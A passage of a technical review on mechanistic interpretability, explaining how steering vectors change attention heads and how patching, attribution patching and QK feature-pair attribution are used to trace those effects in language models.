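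Replacing a head's whole output mixes the effects of its two circuits. To separate them, the experimenter can freeze the attention patterns by running the model with the steering vector but forcing the heads to use the attention weights from the unsteered run. The steering vector can then change what the heads copy but not which tokens they attend to. Freezing the values instead lets it change only the attention weights. If the model is generating text, each new token needs an unsteered run to record the attention weights or values and a steered run that uses them.

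*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows how different the results of patching attention patterns and patching head outputs can be. The paper studies Ouro-2.6B, a language model that passes its activations through the same layers several times, after light fine-tuning on stories in which people hand on a letter. The model has to name whoever holds the letter after a given number of transfers. In the first prompt, the question follows a chain that leads to a person C, who gives the letter to D, so the answer is D. The second prompt contains the same chain, except that C gives the letter to E, but its question follows another chain and has the answer B. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first run to the second should make the heads look up C in the second prompt and find E. Copying their outputs should carry over D. The model answered E in 71.1%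 of 256 cases with the patterns copied and D in 93.8% with the outputs copied.

### Estimating the effect of every head at once

Patching a thousand heads one at a time takes a thousand runs for each prompt. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the heads at once. Let $u$ be a head's output in the steered run, $u^*$ its output in the unsteered run, and $m$ the logit difference. The simplest version multiplies $u - u^*$ by the gradient of $m$ with respect to the head's output. A single backward pass gives this gradient for every head.

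A gradient describes the slope at one point, and the steered run may be far from it. The version with integrated gradients therefore averages the slope over $T$ intermediate steering strengths:

$$\text{effect} \approx (u - u^*) \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\partial m}{\partial u}\bigg|_{\,h + \frac{i}{T}\alpha s} .$$

For example, suppose a head's output moves from 0 to 2 along some direction and $m$ is the square of that output, so the true effect is 4. The slope is 0 at the start, which gives an estimate of 0, and 4 at the end, which gives an estimate of 8. Averaging the estimates over ten strengths gives 4.4.

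Because every head changes as the strength increases, the result is closer to a head's share of the joint effect than to the effect of patching that head alone. Moving one head at a time along its own path matches single-head patching better but takes far more compute. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for an 8-billion-parameter model.

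The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which applied the one-gradient version to connections between components, found only a weak correlation with real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice too large on average. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. If $\delta = u - u^*$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$, the leading error is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, and its size relative to the estimate $\hat\Delta$ gives a reliability score:

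$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|} .$$

A score near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate. One head in GPT-2, known for detecting repeated words, had a score of 1.32, and it ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. On another small model, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

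The second-order term can also correct the one-gradient estimates. On Llama-3.1-8B, in a task about who receives an object, those estimates were off by an average of 20% of the range of true effects for the five most important components. Correcting them in five small steps cut the error to 3.5%. On factual recall, the same correction only reduced the error from 53% to 49%, so a ranking for that task would still need checking by direct patching.

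Queries and keys are a particular problem for gradient estimates because they feed straight into the softmax. If two scores are 10 and 0, the first token gets more than 99.99% of the weight and the slope is almost flat, so a gradient would miss this head even though lowering the first score to 0 would halve that weight. *AtP* (2024) found many such misses among queries and keys. It corrects for them by recomputing the softmax with the changed query or key, then multiplying the resulting change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Without this step, attribution patching is biased towards finding that steering works through values, so it shouldn't be the only evidence for that conclusion. It makes sense to screen all the heads with gradients first, then directly patch the highest-ranked heads and any others with a high $\tilde R$.

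### What a fixed vector does inside a head

Some of what a steering vector can do to a head follows from the algebra. Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the position that attends, $x_k$ the residual stream at a position it might attend to, and $s$ the steering vector with its strength included. The query and key matrices combine into one matrix $W = W_Q^\top W_K / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Ignoring normalisation, the steered score is

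$$(x_q + s)^\top W (x_k + s) = x_q^\top W x_k + x_q^\top W s + s^\top W x_k + s^\top W s .$$

The term $x_q^\top W x_k$ is the original score. If the experimenter steers every position, $x_q^\top W s$ and $s^\top W s$ are the same for every token the head could attend to, because neither contains $x_k$. Adding the same number to every score does not change the softmax weights. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 5 and 4.

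Only $s^\top W x_k$ can change the attention weights, because it differs from token to token. If it adds 1 to the second score and nothing to the first, both scores are 2 and the weights become 0.5 each. This term depends on how well the vector, acting as a query, matches what is already at each position, and researchers can divide it further among pairs of features. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2025) likewise proved that, inside a head, adding the same vector to every key has no effect on attention, while adding the same vector to every query redistributes it.

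The values are simpler. Each one gains $W_V s$, and since the attention weights sum to one, the head's output gains

$$W_O W_V s$$

whatever the pattern. The head turns one fixed vector into another and adds it to the residual stream on every token, even when it attends to nothing relevant.

Steering only the generated tokens gives a different result, because a generated token then attends to both steered and unsteered positions. The terms $x_q^\top W s + s^\top W s$ are added only to the scores of generated tokens, so they no longer cancel, and they shift attention between the prompt as a whole and the response as a whole. In the value path, only the generated tokens carry $W_V s$, so the head adds $W_O W_V s$ multiplied by its total attention weight on those tokens.

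To see both cases, suppose the two tokens have values of 0 and 4 along some direction, steering changes the weights from (0.73, 0.27) to (0.5, 0.5), and it adds 1 to the value of each steered token. The head's output along that direction is:

| Pattern and values used | Both tokens steered | Only the second token steered |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered pattern, unsteered values | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Steered pattern, unsteered values | 2.00 | 2.00 |
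| Unsteered pattern, steered values | 2.08 | 1.35 |
| Steered pattern, steered values | 3.00 | 2.50 |

Steering both tokens produces an increase of 1.92, with 0.92 from the pattern and 1.00 from the values. Steering only the second token produces an increase of 1.42, with 0.92 from the pattern and 0.27 from the values. The remaining 0.23 arises because the head attends more to the token whose value went up, so neither freezing test can assign that part to one circuit.

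When only the prompt is steered, the queries at generated tokens don't contain the vector directly, so the only new term left is $x_q^\top W s$, and it applies only to prompt tokens. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) compared attention maps in Gemma-2-2B and found that steering only the prompt altered a narrower part of the map than steering the full sequence. Full-sequence steering sharply reduced tokens' attention to themselves and the attention among the instruction's content words. A finding about attention from one setup may therefore not hold in another.

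Real models don't follow this algebra exactly. Normalisation rescales the residual stream separately at each position, so the vector doesn't enter every key at exactly the same size. Most current open models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The two terms that cancelled above then vary with distance, so they can favour nearer or more distant tokens, though still regardless of what those tokens contain. Torop and colleagues leave rotary embeddings out of their proof but say that including them requires only minor changes.

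The algebra also assumes that the change is the same at every position, which is exactly true only where the vector is added. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky et al., 2026) measured how quickly the change becomes less uniform in a Qwen model. One layer after the vector, the change at a typical token still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average change. For vectors added early, the similarity fell to about 0.3 before rising again near the output. The algebra should therefore roughly predict how heads just after the vector behave, but heads ten layers later need to be tested.

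In most experiments, values matter more than attention patterns when the vector is added to the residual stream. Cheng and colleagues found that freezing attention patterns reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average, while freezing values reduced it by 64%. Frozen values exclude both the constant $W_V s$ and whatever earlier steered layers have written into the residual stream.

### Vectors trained to improve mathematics

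Sinii and colleagues studied vectors that make a model better at reasoning problems, so their results are closer to deduction vectors than most work on steering. They started with a vector of zeros at one layer and trained it by reinforcement learning, rather than computing it from examples. They rewarded answers that an automatic checker accepted and kept the model's weights fixed. They repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

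A single steering vector gave the Qwen model most of the gain from full fine-tuning. With sampled text, the model scored 14.3 without steering, 40.0 with a vector at layer 14, and 43.8 after full fine-tuning. Part of the gap between 14.3 and 43.8 has little to do with mathematics, though, because the unsteered model scored 24.8 when it always chose the most probable token.

The last-layer vector is the easiest to explain because no attention head or MLP comes after it, so it can only raise or lower the scores of tokens. It raised the Qwen model's performance to 29.4, which is about half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues compared the vector with the direction for each token in the output matrix, and the best match was "To". Over 1,000 problems, the vector raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, almost entirely at the start of the answer. When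 they removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. This is probably because answers that begin "To find..." tend to go on to work through the problem.

In the Llama model, the corresponding word was "Step". The last-layer vector was weaker there, raising the score only from 11.7 to 14.7, and it matched any single token less closely. Adding "Step" to the prompt still helped. When the model always chose the most probable token, the word worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector keeps affecting every later token. Training on a second dataset produced the same two words.

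The vector added after the penultimate layer raised the Qwen model's score further, to 36.9. This vector passes through one more block of attention and MLP, so Sinii and colleagues inserted it at different points to find out which part of the block mattered. It did about as well as the last-layer vector when they added it after the whole block. It kept more than half of its gain when they added it after attention but before the MLP, so much of the effect runs through the MLP.

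Sinii and colleagues then put the vector into the query, key or value projection of one head at a time. It made little difference in any query or key projection, or in most value projections, but in one head's value projection it closed the remaining gap to the full effect. By the algebra above, this makes the head add the same vector on every token regardless of its attention pattern, so another fixed vector placed just before the MLP should work as well. They trained one there, and it scored 38.8.

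The result was less clear for the Llama model, where adding the vector after attention kept about 70% of the vector's gain and no single query, key or value accounted for the rest. The researchers then steered whole heads, first one at a time and then all except one. No single head accounted for the remaining gain, so several heads may contribute to it. Here too, a vector trained to act after attention did about as well as the original (19.9 against 20.1).

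Sinii and colleagues conclude that these vectors largely bypass attention. The tests support this for the final block, but not as strongly as freezing every attention pattern would. Putting the vector into one query at a time can't reveal an effect that requires many heads to shift attention together. The vector trained after attention shows that a model can get the gain without steered attention, but the original vector may have produced it differently.

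The detailed tests also cover only the last two layers, while most researchers steer near the middle. In the Qwen model, the vectors from all layers except the last changed the final activations in similar ways (cosine similarities of at least 0.75), but the last-layer vector changed them quite differently (about 0.21). Mid-layer vectors therefore probably do more than promote "To". Still, anyone with a vector that improves reasoning can easily check whether it works by changing the opening. They can add the opening token that the vector promotes most to the unsteered prompt, then measure how much of the improvement the token alone doesn't reproduce.

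### Steering that works through attention patterns

Adding a vector to a head's queries produces a different mechanism. The keys and values stay as they were, so the vector can act in that head only by redirecting attention. If $r$ is the vector and $\lambda$ its strength, the score for token $j$ changes by

$$\frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} ,$$

and tokens whose keys align with $r$ gain weight at the expense of the rest. Torop and colleagues steered queries and values separately. In a Llama model, query steering raised multiple-choice accuracy on a truthfulness test from 72.0% to 84.4%, and value steering reached 79.0%. For open-ended answers value steering was clearly better, raising the share of true and informative answers from 46.1% to 83.1%, against 65.8% for queries. Their suggested explanation is that a multiple-choice prompt already contains the right answer,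 so attending to it more is enough.

They also found that vectors added to the queries can be three to eight times as strong as vectors added to the values before the text deteriorates. A vector added to the residual stream affects both, so one strong enough to matter through the queries may already ruin the output through the values. That may be why freezing attention patterns weakens ordinary steering so little.

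In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested whether query steering depends on redirecting attention. They removed from each steering vector the directions along which a head's keys vary most, which reduced how strongly the vector could shift attention between tokens. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation eliminated most of the steering effect.

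Redirecting attention impaired the model's reasoning. In a typical context of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention, and query steering drew attention away from them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.2% to 22.5%. The steered model sometimes wrote that a price was missing when the problem included it. When the researchers removed only the directions that moved attention from those important tokens to the others, accuracy recovered to 66.6% and the vectors kept over 95% of their steering effect. For a vector meant to improve deduction, it would be useful to measure how much attention the premises lose.

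Wu and colleagues provide the clearest case of attention patterns carrying an improvement in multi-step inference. They trained a linear layer that changes Ouro's activations between passes so that it can follow longer chains of letter transfers. On chains of eight transfers, the model got 251 of 256 questions right with this steering and none without it. When they gave the unsteered model only the steered attention patterns, in 16 heads, it got 248 right. The steered model got none right when given the unsteered patterns, and transferring only the values also produced no correct answers. The effect was weaker in a small model trained on graph problems, where steered patterns raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6% and unsteered patterns lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%.

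Unlike a fixed vector, a linear layer changes each token's activation depending on what is already there, so the changes to the keys don't cancel. The task also consists almost entirely of looking up the right line, which is what attention patterns are for. But deduction from a paragraph of premises also involves looking things up, so it would be unsafe to assume that a deduction vector works through values just because other vectors do. Freezing the attention patterns would test this directly.

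### When other heads compensate

As with features, other parts of the model can compensate for a disabled head and hide its importance. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this kind of compensation in a language model recalling facts. When they disabled one attention layer, another layer's contribution to the answer increased, although the model had never been trained with parts switched off.

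*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much a model compensates when one head's output is replaced with its output from another text. It compared the amount the head adds directly to the correct token's score with the amount that score falls after the replacement. If a head adds 2 and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. Over a million tokens, Pythia-1B compensated for many heads in its later layers, but usually only in part, and the amount varied from token to token.

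Part of this compensation comes from heads that normally lower the correct answer's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something. Three heads copy the right name to the output, and two later heads lower the scores of names the model is already predicting. When the three copying heads are disabled, the two later heads have less to suppress, so they lower the right name's score less. This accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads compensated through a different mechanism.

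Opposing heads also explain why one head's effect can exceed 100% of the total. If one head raises the logit difference by 5 and another lowers it by 1, the total is 4 and the first head's share is 125%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved a similar result for patching parts of an activation. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the total only if the rest has an opposing effect. They cite a sentiment direction that scored 109.8%, compared with 100% for patching the complete activation. Methods that search for the largest effect tend to select such parts, and in the paper's experiments the excess inside the network came mostly through attention. A head's unusually large share may therefore result from other components opposing it.

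Putting a head's unsteered output into the steered run can have the same problem. Later heads receive the altered residual stream and may restore part of the steering effect, which makes the patched head look less important than it is. Holding all later heads and MLPs at their steered values prevents this and leaves only the head's direct effect on the logits. The difference between this result and that of the ordinary patch shows how much the later layers compensated for the change or passed it on. Patching heads in groups also helps. If patching either of two heads alone reduces a total effect of 4 by 0.3, a ranking of individual heads would place both near the bottom, but patching the two together might reduce the effect by 3.

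## Explaining why a head attends where it does

If freezing the attention patterns removes much of a steering vector's effect, the vector works partly by changing where heads attend. This result doesn't show why the heads attend to different tokens. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a way to find out, called QK attribution, which splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of SAE features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to.

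### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The score is again $x_q^\top W x_k$, with $x_q$ and $x_k$ the residual streams at the two positions. An SAE for that layer rewrites each residual stream as a sum of features plus a remainder:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + r_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j c_j d_j + r_k .$$

Here $a_i$ and $c_j$ are the features' activities at the two positions and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their decoder directions. The remainders $r_q$ and $r_k$ contain the SAE's bias and the reconstruction error, which Kamath and colleagues list separately. Multiplying out gives

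$$x_q^\top W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i c_j\, d_i^\top W d_j + \sum_i a_i\, d_i^\top W r_k + \sum_j c_j\, r_q^\top W d_j + r_q^\top W r_k .$$

These terms add up exactly to the score. If the model normalises the residual stream before attention, the experimenter first has to rescale every direction as the normalisation did at that position.

Take the prompt "copper is a metal, so copper" again, and a head at the last word that attends to "metal". Suppose two features are active at each position, with the activities in brackets:

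| | "Said of copper" (2) | "Category noun" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Copper" (3) | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 3 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| "Drawing a conclusion" (2) | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 2 × 1 × 0.75 = 1.5 |

The last number in each product is $d_i^\top W d_j$, the score that the pair would contribute if both activities were 1. The four pairs add up to 5.0. If the bias and error terms add up to −1.0, the score is 4.0. Most of the score comes from the match between "copper" and "said of copper", so this head mainly looks up what the text has said about copper. A smaller part comes from looking for a category when a conclusion should come next.

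Fifty active features at each position would give 2,500 pairs, so Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest first. The bias terms are also worth reading because the bias is the same at every position. A large term between the query-side bias and a key-side feature means that the head tends to attend to that feature whatever the current token is.

The score $d_i^\top W d_j$ can be computed from the weights alone, without a prompt. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* gives two reasons why the largest values can mislead: they ignore how active the features usually are, and the two features may never occur in the same text. Liu and Deng compute these scores for a whole dictionary and apply a softmax to each row to identify features that would direct attention to a few others or attract it from many. But this makes every feature in the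 dictionary compete for attention, while on a real prompt only the features present in the text do. The number of pairs is also a problem, since a dictionary of 24,576 features allows about 604 million. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) therefore uses the weights to pick 10,000 candidates for each output feature and then narrows these down further.

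### Which heads carry the link between two features

A head may attend to a token for a clear reason and still contribute nothing to the answer. To find heads whose attention affects the answer, Kamath and colleagues build on attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced. An attribution graph describes how a model processed one prompt. Its nodes are features, and each edge measures how strongly one feature influences a later one. The original graphs took their features from transcoders, sparse networks that resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input.

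Those graphs hold the attention patterns fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same algorithm, explains that this makes the direct effects exact but leaves out any effect a feature has on the attention patterns. For some prompts, this omission makes the graph useless. If the model copies a name from earlier in the text, the graph shows an edge from the name to the output, and the reader learns only that the model output the name because it attended to it.

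Kamath and colleagues add a head loading to each edge, which is the part of the link that one head carries. For a source feature at position $p_s$ and a target feature at position $p_t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\big)\, \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t) .$$

The activities of the two features are $a_s$ and $a_t$, and their decoder directions are $v_s$ and $v_t$. The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ form the head's OV circuit, so the bracket measures how strongly the head maps the source direction onto the target direction. The last factor is the attention weight from the target's position to the source's. If the activities are 2 and 1.5, a head with a bracket of 0.8 and an attention weight of 0.5 has a loading of 1.2. Another head attends to the same token with a weight of 0.9, but its bracket is only 0.1, so its loading is 0.27 and its pairs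 are less worth reading than the first head's.

This formula works only if the two features are one layer apart. Over longer distances, information can pass through chains of heads. In a model with 32 heads per layer, a path can go through any one head or skip the layer, which gives 33 options per layer and about 39 million paths across five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so every path must pass through a feature at each layer. They also tried multi-token transcoders, which are sparse replacements for attention layers, and SAEs on the attention outputs. Both limit the paths in the same way, but their errors build up across layers until the error terms dominate the graph.

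The drawback of residual-stream SAEs is that the links through the MLPs are no longer linear. Each link is a gradient at the current activations, so it may hold only for this prompt and may be hard to interpret.

### Cases tested by intervention

All the case studies use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first concerns "induction", which here means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, not inferring general rules. The prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". The heads with high loadings combined a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. An earlier group of heads had marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. The attention scores of these earlier heads came mainly from first-name features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side.

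To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of the total. They changed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only where those heads compute their attention scores, so what the heads copied stayed the same. When they removed the feature, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They needed fewer than half as many heads if they froze the attention patterns of all the others, probably because later heads otherwise compensate.

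A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why a head's score rarely has a single cause. After the second "Aunt Mary", the query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for the token after "Mary", and the query and key features for "aunt or uncle" matched each other. The cross terms between these two pairs were weak. Naming only the largest pair would have left out half of the mechanism.

In the antonym example, the prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit", and the model answers "grand". A small set of heads carried the links from "small" features to "large" features. When the researchers suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to say "grand" and began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar, weaker effect. These results are good evidence about what makes the heads attend,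 but weaker evidence about how they turn "small" into "large". A separate study of weights, *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, found directions that such heads seem to invert, but manipulating those directions gave no conclusive result.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with three years as options. A query feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question matched a "correct answer" feature on the right option. The query-side bias also matched the "correct answer" feature, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside multiple-choice questions. Suppressing that feature on option B and adding it to A or C changed the model's choice accordingly. It remained unclear how the model had worked out which option was correct, because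 error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

*“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* challenges this account with prompts that list the options before the question. A model reads from left to right, so it can't mark an option as correct before it has seen the question. Yet several Llama models did nearly as well on these prompts as on question-first ones, using almost the same heads. Claude is a different model, so both results can be right. Luger and colleagues also found that, on ordinary text, one answer-selection head in Claude attends to whatever content the model has marked as relevant, including the sentiment of a review or the next speaker in a dialogue. Such a head might use different pairs of features for the two prompt formats, in which case a QK attribution for one format would miss the pairs that matter in the other.

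The example closest to logic is a question about whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads ("concordance heads") attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another group ("discordance heads") did so when they clashed. "Yellow" and "banana" features raised the attention score in the first group and lowered it in the second, while "red" and "banana" features did the reverse. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

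Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads, perhaps because several things must fit before the model answers "Yes". The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23, apparently by detecting numbers five apart without first computing the sum.

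In deduction tests that ask whether a statement is true, a model might check whether the statement fits a premise without deriving anything. A steering vector could then raise the model's score by making that check more sensitive. QK attribution could help detect this, because the top feature pairs would match words or properties in the statement with those in a single premise.

### Comparing a steered run with an unsteered one

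To apply QK attribution to an intervention, the experimenter feeds both runs the same text, so that every pair of positions exists in both. The next step is to choose heads that patching has shown to matter, compute the pair terms in each run, and subtract. With primes for the steered run, the change for one pair is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \big(a_i' c_j' - a_i c_j\big)\, d_i^\top W d_j .$$

Suppose steering raises the "drawing a conclusion" feature at the last "copper" from 2 to 4 and the "category noun" feature at "metal" from 1 to 1.5, and does not change the other two features.

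| Pair | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Copper" and "said of copper" | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| "Copper" and "category noun" | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| "Drawing a conclusion" and "said of copper" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "Drawing a conclusion" and "category noun" | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The largest query-key feature pair in the steered run was the second largest before steering, and it accounts for 3.0 of the total change of 3.35. Half of that 3.0 comes from the stronger query feature alone and a quarter from the stronger key feature alone. The remaining quarter requires both, so restoring one side at a time would attribute it to whichever side was restored.

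The terms that involve the bias or the error need the same subtraction. If most of the change in score comes from the error terms, the labelled features don't explain it.

A higher score also doesn't guarantee more attention, because the softmax compares each token with all the others. If $\delta_k$ is the total change in the score of token $k$, its attention weight $A_k$ becomes

$$A_k' = \frac{A_k\, e^{\delta_k}}{\sum_m A_m\, e^{\delta_m}} .$$

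Suppose "metal" had an attention weight of 0.2 and its score rises by 3.35. Its weight rises to 0.88 if no other score changes, but only to 0.40 if every other score rises by 2.35. The experimenter must therefore also compute the pair terms for the competing tokens and look for pairs whose terms change by different amounts at different tokens.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores but not the competition between them. Negative terms are available for every token, but someone has to search them by hand for the ones that matter. Under steering, a premise might gain attention only because a distracting sentence lost it, in which case the list of pairs for the premise would not change. Luger and colleagues add that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by giving A higher scores, and that studying a single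 pair of tokens cannot reveal such a rule.

Rotary position embeddings also complicate the algebra, because they make $W$ a different matrix for each distance between tokens. The same two features can contribute 3.0 at one distance and 1.0 at another. If two runs use the same text, the distances are the same, so the subtraction remains exact as long as $W$ includes the rotation. Generalising from one prompt to a longer one is riskier. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their account of the Aunt Sally case, although a text with two aunts would presumably require the model to prefer the more recent one.

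Their case studies include no problems in deduction, abduction or the inference of general rules, and they don't compare attributions with and without a steering vector. The later studies by Luger and colleagues don't either. Using pair terms to explain a reasoning vector therefore extends the published method, and anyone who tries it should confirm the top pairs by editing those features inside the QK circuit, as Kamath and colleagues did. It is worth trying only if attention patterns account for a fair part of the vector's effect. They seem to account for almost none of the effect of the late-layer mathematics vector that Sinii and colleagues traced in a Qwen model.

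### Later ways of decomposing attention

QK attribution can find only what the SAE has a feature for. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) work directly with queries and keys instead. They collect keys that match the query in some respect and keys that don't, average the products $q k^\top$ in each group, and subtract one average from the other.

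For example, suppose the first coordinate of a query is 1 when the question is about fruit and −1 when it is about animals, and the second coordinate is always 1. Keys follow the same scheme, and both categories are equally common. The product of the first coordinates averages 1 for matching keys and −1 for the rest, while the product of the second coordinates averages 1 in both groups. The difference is

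$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which correctly shows that one dimension carries the category. In larger cases, a singular value decomposition of the difference gives the number of dimensions and their directions.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, Lee and colleagues studied heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping these components between the keys of two items moved some, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other. They also studied prompts that place objects in labelled boxes and ask which box holds a given object. Some heads found the box through both its order in the text, which took two or three dimensions, and the name of the object, which took nine or ten. Swapping both sets of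 components moved most of the attention.

Finding the right premise in a paragraph is a similar lookup, so this method could work for a deduction vector. An experimenter could contrast the premises that a conclusion needs with those it doesn't, then measure whether steering strengthens the match. However, the experimenter has to decide in advance what to contrast. The method also leaves part of each score unexplained, and Lee and colleagues report how much.

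In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace those components write to, without which a head would not have attended to a given token. Their method needs neither an SAE nor a contrast. They take the candidate directions from a singular value decomposition of $W$. To keep the calculation linear, they replace the softmax with the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

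Their successor method, ACC++, uses the softmax itself (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*). It treats each combination of an earlier component and a direction as a separate signal, estimates how much each signal adds to the attention weight, and removes the strongest ones until the weight falls below a threshold. It recomputes the weights of all tokens after every removal, so a signal counts only if it favours the attended token over the others. It also applies the rotary rotation to the residual streams beforehand, so each head needs only one matrix.

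Accounting for the competition made the explanations much smaller. On sentences where Gemma-2 2B must name the person who receives something, the average circuit shrank from 688 components to 87, and from 7,086 connections to 215. Labelling the signals is less reliable. A language model's description of a signal passed a statistical test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. Franco and colleagues also found that the same heads receive different signals when the prompt is reworded, which is a reason to repeat any attribution on several templates. A steering vector is also added to the residual stream, so ACC++ could treat it as a component and show which of a head's directions the vector uses.

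Another group of methods replaces the attention layer. Some behaviours appear to be spread over several heads, so a single head may be the wrong unit to explain. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found that limiting each feature to one head took two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy as letting features combine heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a layer of many small heads, called Lorsa, in which each head writes in only one direction and few are active at a time. The layer was clearly worse when its heads' QK circuits had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, so the reasons for attending may not reduce to one pair of directions.

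In February 2026, OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, combined Lorsa with transcoders to make what it calls complete replacement models, in which both attention and MLPs consist of sparse features. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a public version for Qwen3-1.7B that lists the top query and key features behind each Lorsa unit's attention. This is probably the easiest way to try QK attribution on a logic prompt without training anything. Luger and colleagues caution that units with one output direction split a behaviour such as copying into many pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the weight matrices into small parts and studies which query and key parts interact, so far in a small model.

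Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that shows a head's behaviour over a large body of text along with its QK attributions. It helps researchers check whether a head that looks important on one task has a wider role. For example, earlier work had studied one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku for its role in measuring line width, but the head also joined the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776.

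Another head attends to things that don't belong. In 98% of 185 sentences that listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This was hard to see in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". In the top feature pair, the query feature stood for Ivory Coast and the key feature for things Zambian, which an earlier head had written at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08.

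Even a clear attribution may not predict what a head does on other inputs. For the head that joins the tokens of a year, the top pair was a feature for "1" and a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

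## Testing which changed features affect the answer

A feature can change a great deal with little effect on the answer. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which it completes with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by how much their activity helped predict the model's answers. Setting the top feature to zero only changed the probability to 0.353. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter of the size. They picked this example afterwards, using a rule that required a contrast in this direction, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

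### Restoring and inserting one feature

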